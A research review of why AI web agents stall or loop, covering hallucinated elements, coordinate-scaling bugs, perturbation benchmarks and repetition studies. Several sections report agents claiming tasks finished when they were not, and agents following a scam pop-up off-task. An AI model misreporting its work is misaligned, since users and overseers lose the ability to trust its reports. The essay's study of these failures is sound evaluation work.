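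Agents that rely mainly on the DOM can miss a button that exists only as a picture. *Machine-Readable Ads* (2025) tested such agents on a banner containing a picture of an "Order Now" button. The whole banner was a link, but no agent clicked it in ten runs per model. Agents began to click after the researchers placed a real HTML button on top. Ignoring an advertisement isn't a stall, but an agent would get stuck if such a picture were the only way to continue.

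Screenshots can omit parts of some standard controls. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a screenshot-based agent that clicked the same dropdown menu nine times and then gave up. The browser draws the options for this kind of menu outside the page, so they never appeared in the screenshot, and the agent could not see that its clicks were opening the menu.

### What screenshots, the DOM and accessibility trees leave out

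The table compares complete versions of the three representations, before a developer trims them to save space.

| Feature of the page | Screenshot | DOM | Accessibility tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon with no text or label | Shows the symbol but not its meaning | Contains the element, sometimes with a clue in its code name | Lists a control with no name |
| Div that acts as a button | Usually looks like a button | Shows a div; a script determines what it does | May not identify it as a button |
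| Button drawn inside a picture | Shows it | Contains only the picture | Contains only the picture and any description |
| Control further down the page | Omits it until the agent scrolls | Usually contains it | Usually contains it |
| Control under a dialog | Shows that something covers it | Contains it, often with no direct sign of the overlap | May still list it |
| Options in a standard dropdown | Can omit them even when the menu is open | Contains them | Usually lists them |
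| Hidden form field | Omits it | Contains it | Omits it |

Combining a screenshot with one of the text representations fills many of these gaps, but it doesn't help with an unfamiliar icon that has no label. Accessibility trees can also lack whole groups of controls. *ScaleCUA* (2025) found this in built-in macOS programs such as System Settings, and recovered the missing controls by detecting them in screenshots.

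### Elements that do not exist

An agent can also try to use a control that the page doesn't have, such as a search box on a site without one. Researchers call this element hallucination. The harness can't find the element, so it executes nothing and the page stays the same. The agent may then assume again that the control exists.

How often this happens depends heavily on how the agent specifies its actions. When Aghzal and colleagues had GPT-5 nano write out the action and its target, 34.0% of its actions were invalid, compared with 2.0% when it chose a number from a list of available actions. But the researchers found that the model tended to pick arbitrarily from the list when it was uncertain, so its valid actions weren't necessarily useful.

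Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, looked for the cause of agents' failures in the internal computations that produce a model's output, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. They ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on live websites from Online-Mind2Web. At each step, their software gave the model a list of available actions, with an instruction to choose only from that list. They counted any other action as a hallucination. Across 300 runs, 32.6% of the 2,071 actions were hallucinations.

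The invented elements often had names such as "Search", "Find" or "Explore", which described what the model was trying to do. In one run, the model had to find a 2022 Tesla on a car dealer's site. It tried to type into a search field that wasn't on the list, although it could have clicked "Shop". When the researchers decoded the model's intermediate layers into words, the later layers converged on these generic labels if the model had invented an element, and on labels from the actual page if it had chosen a real one.

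They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. If $h$ is the list of numbers that represents this activity at one layer, a probe typically estimates the probability of a hallucination as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Hallucinated actions were partly predictable before the model had written anything. A probe using the model's activity at the end of the prompt reached an AUC of 0.80, which means it scores a randomly chosen hallucinated action above a randomly chosen valid one 80% of the time.

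To test whether this activity affects the output, the researchers shifted $h$ along the direction $w$ while the model was writing its action. This technique, called steering, corrected up to 85% of hallucinations but turned 7% of valid actions into hallucinations. If those rates held for the whole dataset, the share of hallucinated actions would fall from 32.6% to

$$0.326 \times 0.15 + 0.674 \times 0.07 \approx 9.6\%$$

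The corrected actions would all be on the list, but they wouldn't necessarily advance the task.

The study explains less about why the model hallucinates. Adjusting selected internal components fixed at most 8.9% of cases, which suggests that no small part of the model is responsible. Steering also lost much of its effect when the researchers changed the list from JSON, a data format, to numbered text, so the direction they had found was apparently tied to the list's format as well as to hallucination. When they removed the valid action that the model had chosen and ran the step again, the model invented an action in 38% of cases. The absence of a suitable option can therefore contribute to hallucination but often doesn't produce it.

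These results come from one 7-billion-parameter model that worked from text alone. They also depend on the software listing every usable element. If the software missed a real search box, the model's attempt to use it would count as a hallucination. The study measured individual actions, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations led to stalls.

### Correct decisions that become wrong clicks

An agent can choose the right control and locate it accurately but still click in the wrong place. Han found this while building an agent for a competition on live websites, using Claude Opus 4.6 throughout. None of the 1,312 clicks in the first full run landed in the right-hand or bottom quarter of the screen. The harness sent 1920 × 1080 pixel screenshots, but the service that ran the model reduced them to about 1440 × 810. The model gave coordinates for the smaller image, and the harness applied them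 to the full-size page without converting them.

Each click therefore landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. For a target at $(X, Y)$, the size of the miss in pixels was

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{X^2 + Y^2}$$

A click on a button at (40, 20), near the top left corner, would land only 11 pixels off and might still work. For a button at (1600, 200), it would land 403 pixels off. This kind of error is hard to recognise because some clicks succeed. It also easily causes stalls, because the model can look again, find the button in the same place and give the same accurate coordinates, which the harness misapplies again.

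Han corrected the scaling error in the coordinate conversion and compared the two versions on 24 tasks. Successes rose from 8 to 20, and runs that reached the step limit fell from 16 to one. This is the strongest evidence here that missed clicks can cause stalls on a large scale. The new version included other changes, but Han attributes most of the improvement to the coordinates. The older version could also skip navigation by opening web addresses directly, which the newer one could not do. The size of the effect applies only to this model and software.

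Accurate clicks can also fail to take effect. Some pages contain an iframe, a separate page embedded in the main one, often for a chart or document. In one test, Han's script clicked an iframe three times with ordinary mouse clicks and nothing happened, but a command sent directly to the element worked. Text can also get lost, because the browser sends keystrokes to whichever field is active. If the agent's click slightly misses a text box, the text goes to another field or nowhere. In 15 of 70 development tasks, the model entered the same input more than once.

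Scaling errors may also explain some failures that other researchers attribute to the model. They could account for part of the drop at 4K resolution in *UI-CUBE*, if software shrank the large screenshots without converting the coordinates correctly. A Reddit user in *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* complained that an agent announced a click at (637, 20) and then clicked at (1274, 40). The study treats this as an inaccurate output, but both coordinates exactly doubled, which suggests a conversion error in the software. Another user's agent got stuck "generating null coordinates to click", so it had no location to click.

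## What happens when a page does not respond as the agent expects?

The misplaced clicks in Han's experiment missed their targets. But an agent can also click the right control and get an unexpected result because the site is slow, a pop-up appears, or the control works in an unusual way. Researchers study this with perturbations, which are changes to a website on which a task works. They then give agents the same task on the changed site.

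### The StressWeb experiment

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from 2025 on ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and a cloud file manager. They first wrote 149 tasks, then had software generate sites to support them and checked the results by hand. Each model attempted every task under seven conditions, for a total of 1,043 runs per model. Computer science graduate students provided a human baseline.

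The model could take up to 100 steps. At each step, it received the page's HTML, the current screenshot and the two before it, and a list of its earlier actions and their outcomes. After every action, a script compared the page with a list of checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field. The main score is the share of checkpoints passed, so an agent can score well above zero without finishing a task.

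| Condition | What changed | Checkpoints passed by models | Average steps, models | Average steps, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 54.3% | 62 | 7.0 |
| DOM noise | Fragmented text and decoy elements in the code | 49.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Layout changes | Resized, rotated and shifted elements | 45.8% | 64 | 7.0 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries failed at random, with a probability of 35% | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
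| Pop-ups | Windows interrupted the task | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |
| Announced double click | Some controls needed a double click, and the page said so | 31.3% | 87 | 7.8 |
| Unannounced double click | The same, without the notice | 26.2% | 91 | 7.7 |

The students passed every checkpoint in every condition. Bai and colleagues report a clean average of 54.3% for the models, although the eight scores they list average 53.9%.

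The researchers conclude that agents cope fairly well with changes to what they see, less well with unreliable actions, and worst with changed rules. The double-click conditions do stand out, but the evidence for the rest of the ranking is weak. Layout changes lowered scores slightly more than failed actions did, and a different failure rate could have reversed the order of several conditions.

A later benchmark, *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), only partly matches StressWeb's results. It tested seven agents, built on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, on 207 web and phone tasks with and without interference. Changes to appearance again lowered success the least, by 16.0% in relative terms. Controls that behaved unusually lowered it by 23.1%, and delays and interruptions by 35.3%. Runs were limited to ten steps, however, so waiting or dismissing an interruption used a much larger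 share of an agent's steps than it would have in StressWeb.

The human baseline shows that the tasks remained possible, but not how a newcomer would do. The students may already have known the sites, and Bai and colleagues label the baseline an "oracle". The students also needed no more steps without the double-click notice than with it, which is odd if they had to discover the rule.

### A click that must become a double click

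Suppose an agent must open a folder called "Invoices" in the file manager. A single click would normally open the folder, but in the unannounced condition it only highlights it. The agent can tell that the click registered because the page changed. It might conclude that the folder is still loading, that it should have clicked the name instead of the icon, or that there is an "Open" button somewhere. These guesses are reasonable, but they lead to more single clicks or a search for a button that doesn't exist.

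The notice raised all eight models' scores, by about 10 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but by 0.3 for GLM-4.6V. *Affora* (2026), a study of interface design for agents, also found that agents recover better when the page states the remedy explicitly. Even with the notice, every model in StressWeb scored far below its clean result. Bai and colleagues take this as evidence that agents rely on learned conventions and fail to adapt when those conventions no longer hold.

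Another possibility is that the agents had no easy way to double-click. The published prompt shows how to click, fill in a field, type and press keys, but it includes only part of the list of actions, and that part has no double click. If the full list had none either, an agent would have had to click twice in separate actions. Browsers normally recognise a double click only if the two clicks are a fraction of a second apart, and a model usually takes longer than that to choose its next action. Since the notice helped some models considerably, there was probably some way to follow it, but it may have been awkward.

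Other agents have a dedicated double-click action. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) lists one for both EvoCUA and UI-TARS-1.5. In *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026), one agent double-clicked more often than a group of human users (8.8% against 4.5%). So agents that can double-click do use the action, at least where they expect it to work.

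StressWeb's prompt may also have misled agents. It told them to respond to a failed action by adjusting the coordinates or trying another selector, a short piece of code that identifies an element. This is good advice when a click misses, but when a click lands on a folder that needs a double-click, it encourages the agent to keep clicking the same folder in slightly different ways. The prompt also told agents to declare failure only if the task was impossible, which would have discouraged them from stopping.

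The experiment therefore shows that these models, with this software and these instructions, rarely worked out or applied the new rule. It doesn't show how much of the problem lies in the models. Bai and colleagues could find out by repeating the two conditions with an explicit double-click action.

### What the repetition counts show

Bai and colleagues also measured the percentage of runs in which the agent took the same type of action with the same parameters at least twice in a row.

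| Label in the study | Longest sequence | Total repeats | Runs with a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 54 | 1,599 | 58.4% |
| DOM | 64 | 1,920 | 61.7% |
| Chaos | 44 | 1,659 | 72.5% |
| Failure | 28 | 2,462 | 83.2% |
| Perturbed | 32 | 1,442 | 69.1% |
| RemapE | 65 | 4,588 | 96.6% |
| Remap | 92 | 4,874 | 96.0% |

"Chaos" is the condition with layout changes, and "RemapE" and "Remap" are the announced and unannounced double clicks. Two of the other labels don't match the rest of the study. "DOM" is presumably DOM noise, so "Perturbed" is probably pop-ups. The mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between clean pages and double clicks, but it makes the table unreliable evidence on whether pop-ups cause loops.

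The table also probably covers fewer runs than it appears to. All seven percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 149 (87 of 149 is 58.4%, for example, and 143 of 149 is 96.0%). Eight models would have produced 1,192 runs per condition, and the probability that seven percentages from that many runs would all happen to match fractions of 149 is less than 1 in 500,000. The table therefore probably describes one run per task, most likely by a single model that the study doesn't name. Bai and colleagues' description of repetition under the double-click rule as "nearly universal" may be true of only one of their eight models.

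On that reading, the model repeated itself about 11 times per run on clean pages and 33 times when it had to discover the double click. Part of the increase comes from longer runs. If this model's runs were average in length, repeats rose from about 17% of its steps to about 36%.

Repetition was common even on clean pages (58.4%), where nobody had interfered with the sites. Some of it may have been useful, such as pressing "next" twice to move a calendar forward two months, but a sequence of 54 identical actions is almost certainly a stall. Models also averaged 62 steps on clean pages, compared with seven for people, and passed only about half the checkpoints. Agents were already struggling in the clean condition, whether because of their own limitations, the controlling software or the way the generated sites worked, so it does not represent normal operation well.

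Repetition means something different when actions fail at random, because trying again is then the right response. If each action fails independently with a probability of 0.35, the chance that at least one fails in a task of seven actions is

$$1 - 0.65^7 \approx 95\%$$

An agent that made no mistakes and retried each failed action would therefore repeat itself in about 95% of such runs, more than the 83.2% in the table. It would need an average of $7/0.65 \approx 10.8$ steps, close to the 10.3 that people took. In this condition, the percentage of runs with repeated actions doesn't distinguish a stalled agent from a sensible one.

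The announced double click raises a similar problem. An agent that reads the notice and clicks twice in a row has understood the rule, but its second click is counted as a repeat. This can't explain sequences of 65 or 92 identical actions, however. Those sequences are the clearest evidence of loops in the study, and they show that in at least some runs the agent kept the same approach for most of the budget. The counts don't show why a model would persist for so long.

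### Stopping early and carrying on too long

Bai and colleagues describe two ways agents fail under perturbation. In an early collapse, the agent makes a wrong assumption and ends the run. In the other failure, it keeps trying invalid actions, often until the budget runs out.

Their step counts support the second pattern much better. They name GLM-4.6V and GPT-5.2 as models that ended early, but neither model's average fell by more than three steps in any condition. Under the double-click rule, all eight models took more steps than on clean pages, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest increase, at 35. The study's text reports over 60 extra steps for GPT-5.2, but its table shows 29. The averages could still hide some early endings, because runs that reach the limit can offset a few very short ones.

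Faulty connections give much clearer examples of early collapse. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between the agent and the website to simulate common faults. The program could delay a page by ten seconds and show a connection error, or return a server error. They expected an agent to reload the page, as a person would, and also tested a prompt that told it to do so. All the agents used GPT-4o and were tested on three benchmarks: WebArena, REAL (which imitates popular websites) and WebVoyager (which uses live ones). Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average number of steps.

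| Condition | WebArena, limit 20 | REAL, limit 25 | WebVoyager, limit 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4%, 12.6 steps | 17.0%, 18.6 steps | 42%, 17.1 steps |
| Network error | 3.7%, 3.2 steps | 4.5%, 6.3 steps | 2%, 24.4 steps |
| Network error, told to reload | 7.1%, 6.4 steps | 3.6%, 19.0 steps | 41%, 18.0 steps |
| Server error | 5.3%, 3.0 steps | 7.1%, 12.8 steps | 30%, 19.4 steps |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0%, 7.8 steps | 8.9%, 19.7 steps | 41%, 18.1 steps |

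On WebArena, a network error typically ended the run after about three steps, because the agent reported the task as impossible. On WebVoyager, the same fault made runs longer. That agent's software sent it to Google when a page failed, which helped with server errors but not when the connection was down. Kara and colleagues suggest that the model gave up after finding that it could not reach Google. But the average run lasted 24 of its 30 steps, so in many runs the agent must have kept trying for a long time first.

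Telling agents to reload the page brought performance on WebVoyager almost back to normal, so most agents there could recover once they knew what to do. On REAL, the same instruction stopped agents from giving up early and tripled the length of runs with network errors, but it did not raise the success rate.

When a page's scripts are delayed, its buttons can appear before they work. How much this hurt the agents depended on the software that controlled the browser. The agents on WebArena and REAL used Playwright and did noticeably worse when delays exceeded five seconds. The WebVoyager agent used Selenium, and its results declined only when delays exceeded 30 seconds.

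Pop-ups can also lead an agent away from its task instead of stalling it. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually handled ordinary pop-ups with a close button. They then ran the 112 REAL tasks with a pop-up that promised free bitcoin. GPT-4o clicked "accept" in 97.3% of them, GPT-OSS in 98.2% and Qwen2.5-VL in 86.6%. The button led to a prank website, where some agents carried on with their task. One that was meant to be shopping searched the prank site for "laptop". Others noticed the problem and left, but usually ended up on a third site instead of the original one. An agent in this position keeps acting and its screen keeps changing, so a rule that looks for repeated actions would not flag it.

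### Claims of success

Bai and colleagues also compared how many tasks each agent claimed to have completed with how many it had actually completed. Agents claimed too many even on clean pages, and the ratio of claimed to actual successes reached 5.3 under perturbation. At that ratio, at least 81% of the claims were false.

The ratio of claimed to real successes exaggerates how much agents' judgement worsened, because it rises whenever real successes become rarer. Suppose an agent completes 30 tasks on clean pages and claims to have completed 45, a ratio of 1.5. Under a harder condition, it completes 4 and claims 21, a ratio of about 5.3. If it claimed every task it completed, its false claims rose only from 15 to 17.

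*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measure and tests newer models. The researchers ran each of 519 tasks twice on seven self-hosted websites, once normally and once with a change that a competent user could detect and work around. On some pages the first click did nothing. Others loaded slowly, returned temporary errors or displayed false messages that the user's work had been saved. The researchers scored each run by checking the site's stored data, so neither the page's messages nor the agent's report affected the result.

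The changes lowered the success rates of six agents that read pages as text by 17.9 to 27.6 percentage points. When these agents declared a run on a changed page finished, they had failed the task between 54% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 85% (GPT-5.4-mini) of the time. On unchanged pages, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 72.1% of its tasks. If it declared nearly all of its runs there finished, about 28% of those claims were false, roughly half the share on changed pages.

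In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to return an item to an online shop. It submitted the request, received a false confirmation and declared the task finished at step 5 without checking the order. False confirmations like this, where the page reports success but saves nothing, caused failures in 70% of the 504 runs that contained them. The page responds exactly as the agent expects, so the agent has no reason to try again and can only discover the problem by looking at the order again.

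Among agents that read text, only 7% of classified failures involved repetition or another breakdown in acting, while in 75% the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. Yin and colleagues counted a loop when an agent took the same action at least five times in a row. When agents worked from screenshots, such loops made up 72% of classified failures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 63% for Claude Opus 4.7, but false completions were still the main failure for GPT-5.4. The same model can therefore loop or wrongly declare success depending on whether it works from text or screenshots.

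These percentages leave out 432 failed runs that fitted none of the categories. Most ended without the agent declaring success, and about a third reached the 40-step limit. Some were probably stalls in which the agent kept varying its actions, so the true share of stalls is likely higher.

Slow or unreliable responses were among the least damaging changes, unlike in *RealGUINoise*. This may be because agents had four times as many steps in which to wait or retry.

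People also found the changed sites harder. On a subset of 140 tasks, their success rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4% on the first attempt, and from 80.7% to 75.0% when they immediately repeated the task. These drops are smaller than the agents'. The scores are a more believable human baseline than the perfect scores in StressWeb.

### Would newer models cope better?

StressWeb tested only models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the studies above tested a model from the autumn of 2026 on a perturbed website. The best indication of how such models might cope comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of games with no stated rules or goal. A player has to work out what each action does by trying it. The score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, so aimless repetition lowers it (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

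In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026), ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on its ARC-AGI-3 test and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. The models often noticed what an action did without working out how to use it. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to paint the required pattern. A web agent has a similar problem when it sees that a click highlights a folder but cannot work out how to open it. ARC Prize expects agents to fail in the same ways on unfamiliar websites.

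Scores then rose quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that verified scores started at 0.51% at the launch in March and that GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.78% in July. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 later that month and, by November, 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for a version of Gemini 4 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The earlier GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

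Such models would probably discover an unannounced double click more often than the models in StressWeb did. The rule is far simpler than those of most of the games, and an agent can test it with a single action. Yin and colleagues' results don't contradict this, since their models, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, came before the sharp rise in scores. But this is an inference from games to websites, and the improvement might not carry over fully for several reasons.

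An agent has less reason to question what a click does on a familiar-looking website than in a game without instructions, where it clearly has to discover the rules. ARC-AGI-3 games are also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. An agent playing them gets no practice in deciding whether a click failed by chance or will never work, which it has to do when actions fail at random.

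High scores also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only its written notes between steps, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its earlier reasoning. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that retaining earlier reasoning and condensing long histories raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on those games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using software that had the models write each game's rules as a program and test the program against what happened in the game. A web agent that discards its model's earlier reasoning may therefore have to rediscover the same rule on every page, even if the model is capable.

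Cheaper models have improved much less. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% in October, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%. Developers often choose small models for web agents to save money, as Bhathal and Gupta did, so many agents in use may still resemble those in StressWeb.

Even a strong model can be poor at recovering from its mistakes. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) compared eleven models on 169 tasks, testing each task with both detailed and brief instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate but the lowest recovery score. This may be partly because a stronger model avoids the easy mistakes, so the ones it still makes are harder to recover from.

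## Why does a model repeat an action that has already failed?

The longest sequence of identical actions in StressWeb was 92. If an agent repeats its last action with probability $p$ at every step, the chance of 91 repetitions in a row is

$$p^{91}$$

This reaches one half only when $p$ is about 0.992. When $p$ is 0.9, it is below 1 in 10,000. An agent in such a loop must be almost certain to choose the same action again, even after dozens of failures.

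A model repeats a failed action partly because a failed click often leaves the page unchanged, so the model receives nearly the same input again. *CANDID* reports that an agent asked for one new action from the same context often produces the failed action again. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes similar loops in an agent solving a mechanical puzzle, where a failed attempt to move a part left the observed state unchanged. The agent looped less when its observations contained random errors, perhaps because the errors changed its input.

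However, the input changes slightly with each attempt, because the history grows and normally records what the agent did. A person who read that record would try something else, and researchers have several explanations for why a model often doesn't.

### Starting a test in the middle of a loop

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often models continue a loop already under way. They ran agents, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B, on all the WebArena tasks and used a script to find runs with repeated actions. They then checked by hand that the agent was issuing invalid actions and that the website was working. They froze these runs at the third repetition, which they considered more than a person would normally try, and also at the sixth. Each model under test received the frozen history and chose the next action.

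A second model, o4-mini, scored the answer. An agent got 0 if it repeated the action again without noticing the repetition, and 2 if it acknowledged the repetition and tried something else. It got 1, which the benchmark labels "incomplete", if it changed course without mentioning the repetition, since the change might have been a coincidence. Elsewhere in the benchmark, "incomplete" covers aimless searching, such as when an agent with an impossible task keeps looking without inventing a solution or reporting the problem.

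Zhang and colleagues published the share of zeros, $f$, and the average score on a scale from 0 to 1, $u$. The share of answers that scored 1 is therefore $2(1 - f - u)$, which gives the last two columns of this table.

| Model | Repeated the action | Changed course without noticing | Noticed and changed course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.7% | 5% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 31.2% | 11% | 58% |
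| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32.5% | 10% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 33.0% | 11% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.3% | 7% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 34.5% | 17% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.8% | 2% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 11% | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43.5% | 12% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.8% | 6% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 3% | 38% |

The table omits two DeepSeek models because some histories were too long for them and their evaluations were incomplete. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet repeated the action more often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Qwen2.5-7B did about as well as GPT-4o. Models that left the loop usually mentioned the repetition, which suggests that models that notice it are more likely to stop.

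These percentages don't show how often the models would get into a loop themselves, because every run in the test was already stuck and most of the models were continuing a run that another model had started. The test covers only one further action, so it can't show how long a loop would last. It also doesn't identify a cause, because it has no matching histories without the repetitions. The main results combine the third and sixth repetitions, although comparing them could show whether a longer loop is harder to leave.

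All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the other studies discussed here repeats the test with a 2026 model. The closest newer evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' tool-use tasks, where Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes looped even with its full history, though less than two other Gemini models.

### Copying from its own history

Language models tend to continue patterns in the text they receive, and a history full of identical clicks is a strong pattern. Xu, Liu and colleagues studied this tendency in ordinary text in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). They gave a model with 750 million parameters the same sentence up to 100 times and measured the probability it assigned to each word of the next copy. After the sentence appeared once, more than 90% of its words became more likely. Their probability then rose almost steadily with each copy before levelling off.

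Xu and colleagues call this the self-reinforcement effect. It occurred even with sentences of random words, but it was stronger for sentences to which the model already assigned a high probability. An agent's action is text the model has just generated, so it is probably the kind of text that repetition reinforces most. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) tested language models of various sizes and found that ten repetitions made a sentence much more likely in all of them.

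Neither study involved an agent. Ordinary text gives a model no sign that repeating a sentence is a mistake, but an agent usually gets some evidence that its action failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested whether this evidence outweighs the tendency to copy. The experiment gave six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) simulated office tools, such as a calendar and a contact list. Three of the models also had to repair short Python programs.

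For each task, Gumaan took a correct call to a tool and introduced an error, for example by leaving out a required argument. The models then received three versions of the history: one without the faulty call, one with the call and a neutral acknowledgement, and one with the call and its error message. If $a$ is the faulty call and $C$ is the history before it, the total change in its probability splits into two parts:

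$$\log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{P(a \mid C)} = \log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}{P(a \mid C)} + \log\frac{P(a \mid C, a, \text{error})}{P(a \mid C, a, \text{neutral})}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the history at all, and the second is the effect of reporting that the call failed.

With the error message in the history, all six models became more likely to write the faulty call. On average, the probability of each token in the call rose by a factor of about 2.8. When the models had to choose between the faulty call, the correct one and two other wrong ones, the faulty call's share rose from 6% to 54%. On the office tasks, the presence of the call accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message itself made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it mentioned the tool and the argument again. In program repair, error messages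 tended to make a repeat slightly less likely, but copying had a far larger effect.

Gumaan also replaced the faulty call in the history with a short description of what had gone wrong. This removed 76% of the increase and almost eliminated exact repeats. Since only the record of the failure had changed, this is good causal evidence that the text of a failed action can make a model more likely to repeat it.

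The size of the effect in a real run is less certain. Gumaan wrote the errors, and the models would rarely have made them on their own. A real agent chose the failed action itself, so the action's probability was already high and has less room to rise. A higher probability also doesn't always change the output. If the models always picked the most likely next token, they would have repeated the faulty call exactly in 19% of the office tasks, but almost all of these repeats would have come from the three SmolLM2 models (27 to 43%). Two of the other three would never have repeated it.

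Larger models in the same family copied less. A line fitted through all six models would reach zero copying at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time shifts that point to between 20 and 79 billion. Gumaan advises against treating the 38 billion figure as a prediction. The experiment shows that copying causes repetition in small models, but not how much it matters in the much larger models that run most web agents.

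*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat larger models in eight environments, including a simulated online shop. It examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. While writing a reply, the models attended strongly to tokens at about the same position in their earlier replies, as if following a template. Attention to earlier replies also grew as the history got longer, while attention to the environment's messages stayed fairly stable.

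If imitation harms an agent, removing its old replies should help. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points across the eight environments with its full history, and 68.9 when the software cut the history back to the latest exchange every time the history reached twelve exchanges. In the online shop, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 23.3 to 44.4, but GPT-4o-mini's fell from 45.5 to 39.8.

This is weaker evidence for copying than Gumaan's experiment. Cutting the history removes old observations and mistakes as well as old replies, so removing any of these could explain the better scores. The scores also measure task performance, which can improve even if the agent repeats itself just as often.

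### Failing to register the result

An agent may also repeat an action because it treats the failed action as successful. Zhang and colleagues describe a WebArena agent that had to find an order placed on 19 April 2023. The agent concluded that the order wasn't on the first page of the list, and clicked element 1492 to go to page 2. At the next step, it clicked 1492 again to return to page 1, and then a third time to go back to page 2. The page had no element with that number, so the agent stayed on the same page throughout.

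The agent's reasoning makes sense only if it treated each click as a move between the two pages, and therefore as a new action with a different purpose. One model that received this history clicked element 1492 again. Another detected that the repeated clicks had done nothing and chose a different element.

*MIRAGE-Bench* also tests agents when the page doesn't change as they expect. The share of answers that ignored the evidence ranged from 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 56.4% for two Llama models. But an agent that wrongly believes it has succeeded usually moves on to the next step. In one case, an agent messaging two colleagues about their passwords failed to switch conversations, didn't notice, and sent the second person's message to the first. The same kind of mistake can therefore produce either a loop or a confident error, depending on whether the next step needs the same control.

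An agent that keeps only the latest page can't check whether the page changed, but one that has the evidence may still not use it. Gumaan tested something similar by telling models that the faulty call had succeeded. If the models had considered the result, they should have been much less likely to repeat the call after a report of failure than after a report of success. On the office tasks, it made very little difference which report they received, and five of the six models were slightly more likely to repeat the call after a report of failure.

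There is experimental evidence that small models can largely ignore a result stated in plain words. This is different from believing that a failed action worked or overlooking a small change in a screenshot. For web agents, the evidence consists of examples and error rates, which fit the explanation but don't show how many loops it causes. A direct test would show the agent the pages before and after each action, with the changes marked, and measure whether it looped less.

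### Losing the goal or the record of failure

An agent with a long history can lose track of what it has tried and what it is trying to achieve. In December 2025, Chung and colleagues published the main study of this problem on live websites. They split 56 tasks that an agent had already completed into two parts each. The second part depended on the first without repeating all its details. For example, an agent might first look for hotels near an airport and later have to find restaurants near "that airport".

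Between the two parts, the researchers inserted records of unrelated tasks until the history reached a set length, from 25,000 to 150,000 tokens. They then placed the agent on the last page of the last unrelated task and gave it the second part. A run counted as successful only if the agent passed every required checkpoint (4.5 on average).

The four models completed roughly 40 to 50% of the tasks without the unrelated records, but less than 10% in the worst cases with them. At 150,000 tokens, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, and o4-mini's fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. The next table shows how runs ended across all history lengths. The last column gives loops as a share of unsuccessful runs.

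| Model | Succeeded | Looped until the step limit | Reached the limit without looping | Ended too early | Loops among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 30.8% | 16.7% | 35.0% | 16.4% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 44.3% | 32.7% | 6.9% | 52% |
| Llama 4 | 27.0% | 21.2% | 40.0% | 11.6% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 43.2% | 19.4% | 2.7% | 65% |

In many of the runs in the fourth column, the agent was searching the wrong part of a site or the wrong site, although Chung and colleagues describe the runs in that column as inefficient progress. Some of these agents had stalled without looping, so the third column probably understates how often agents got stuck.

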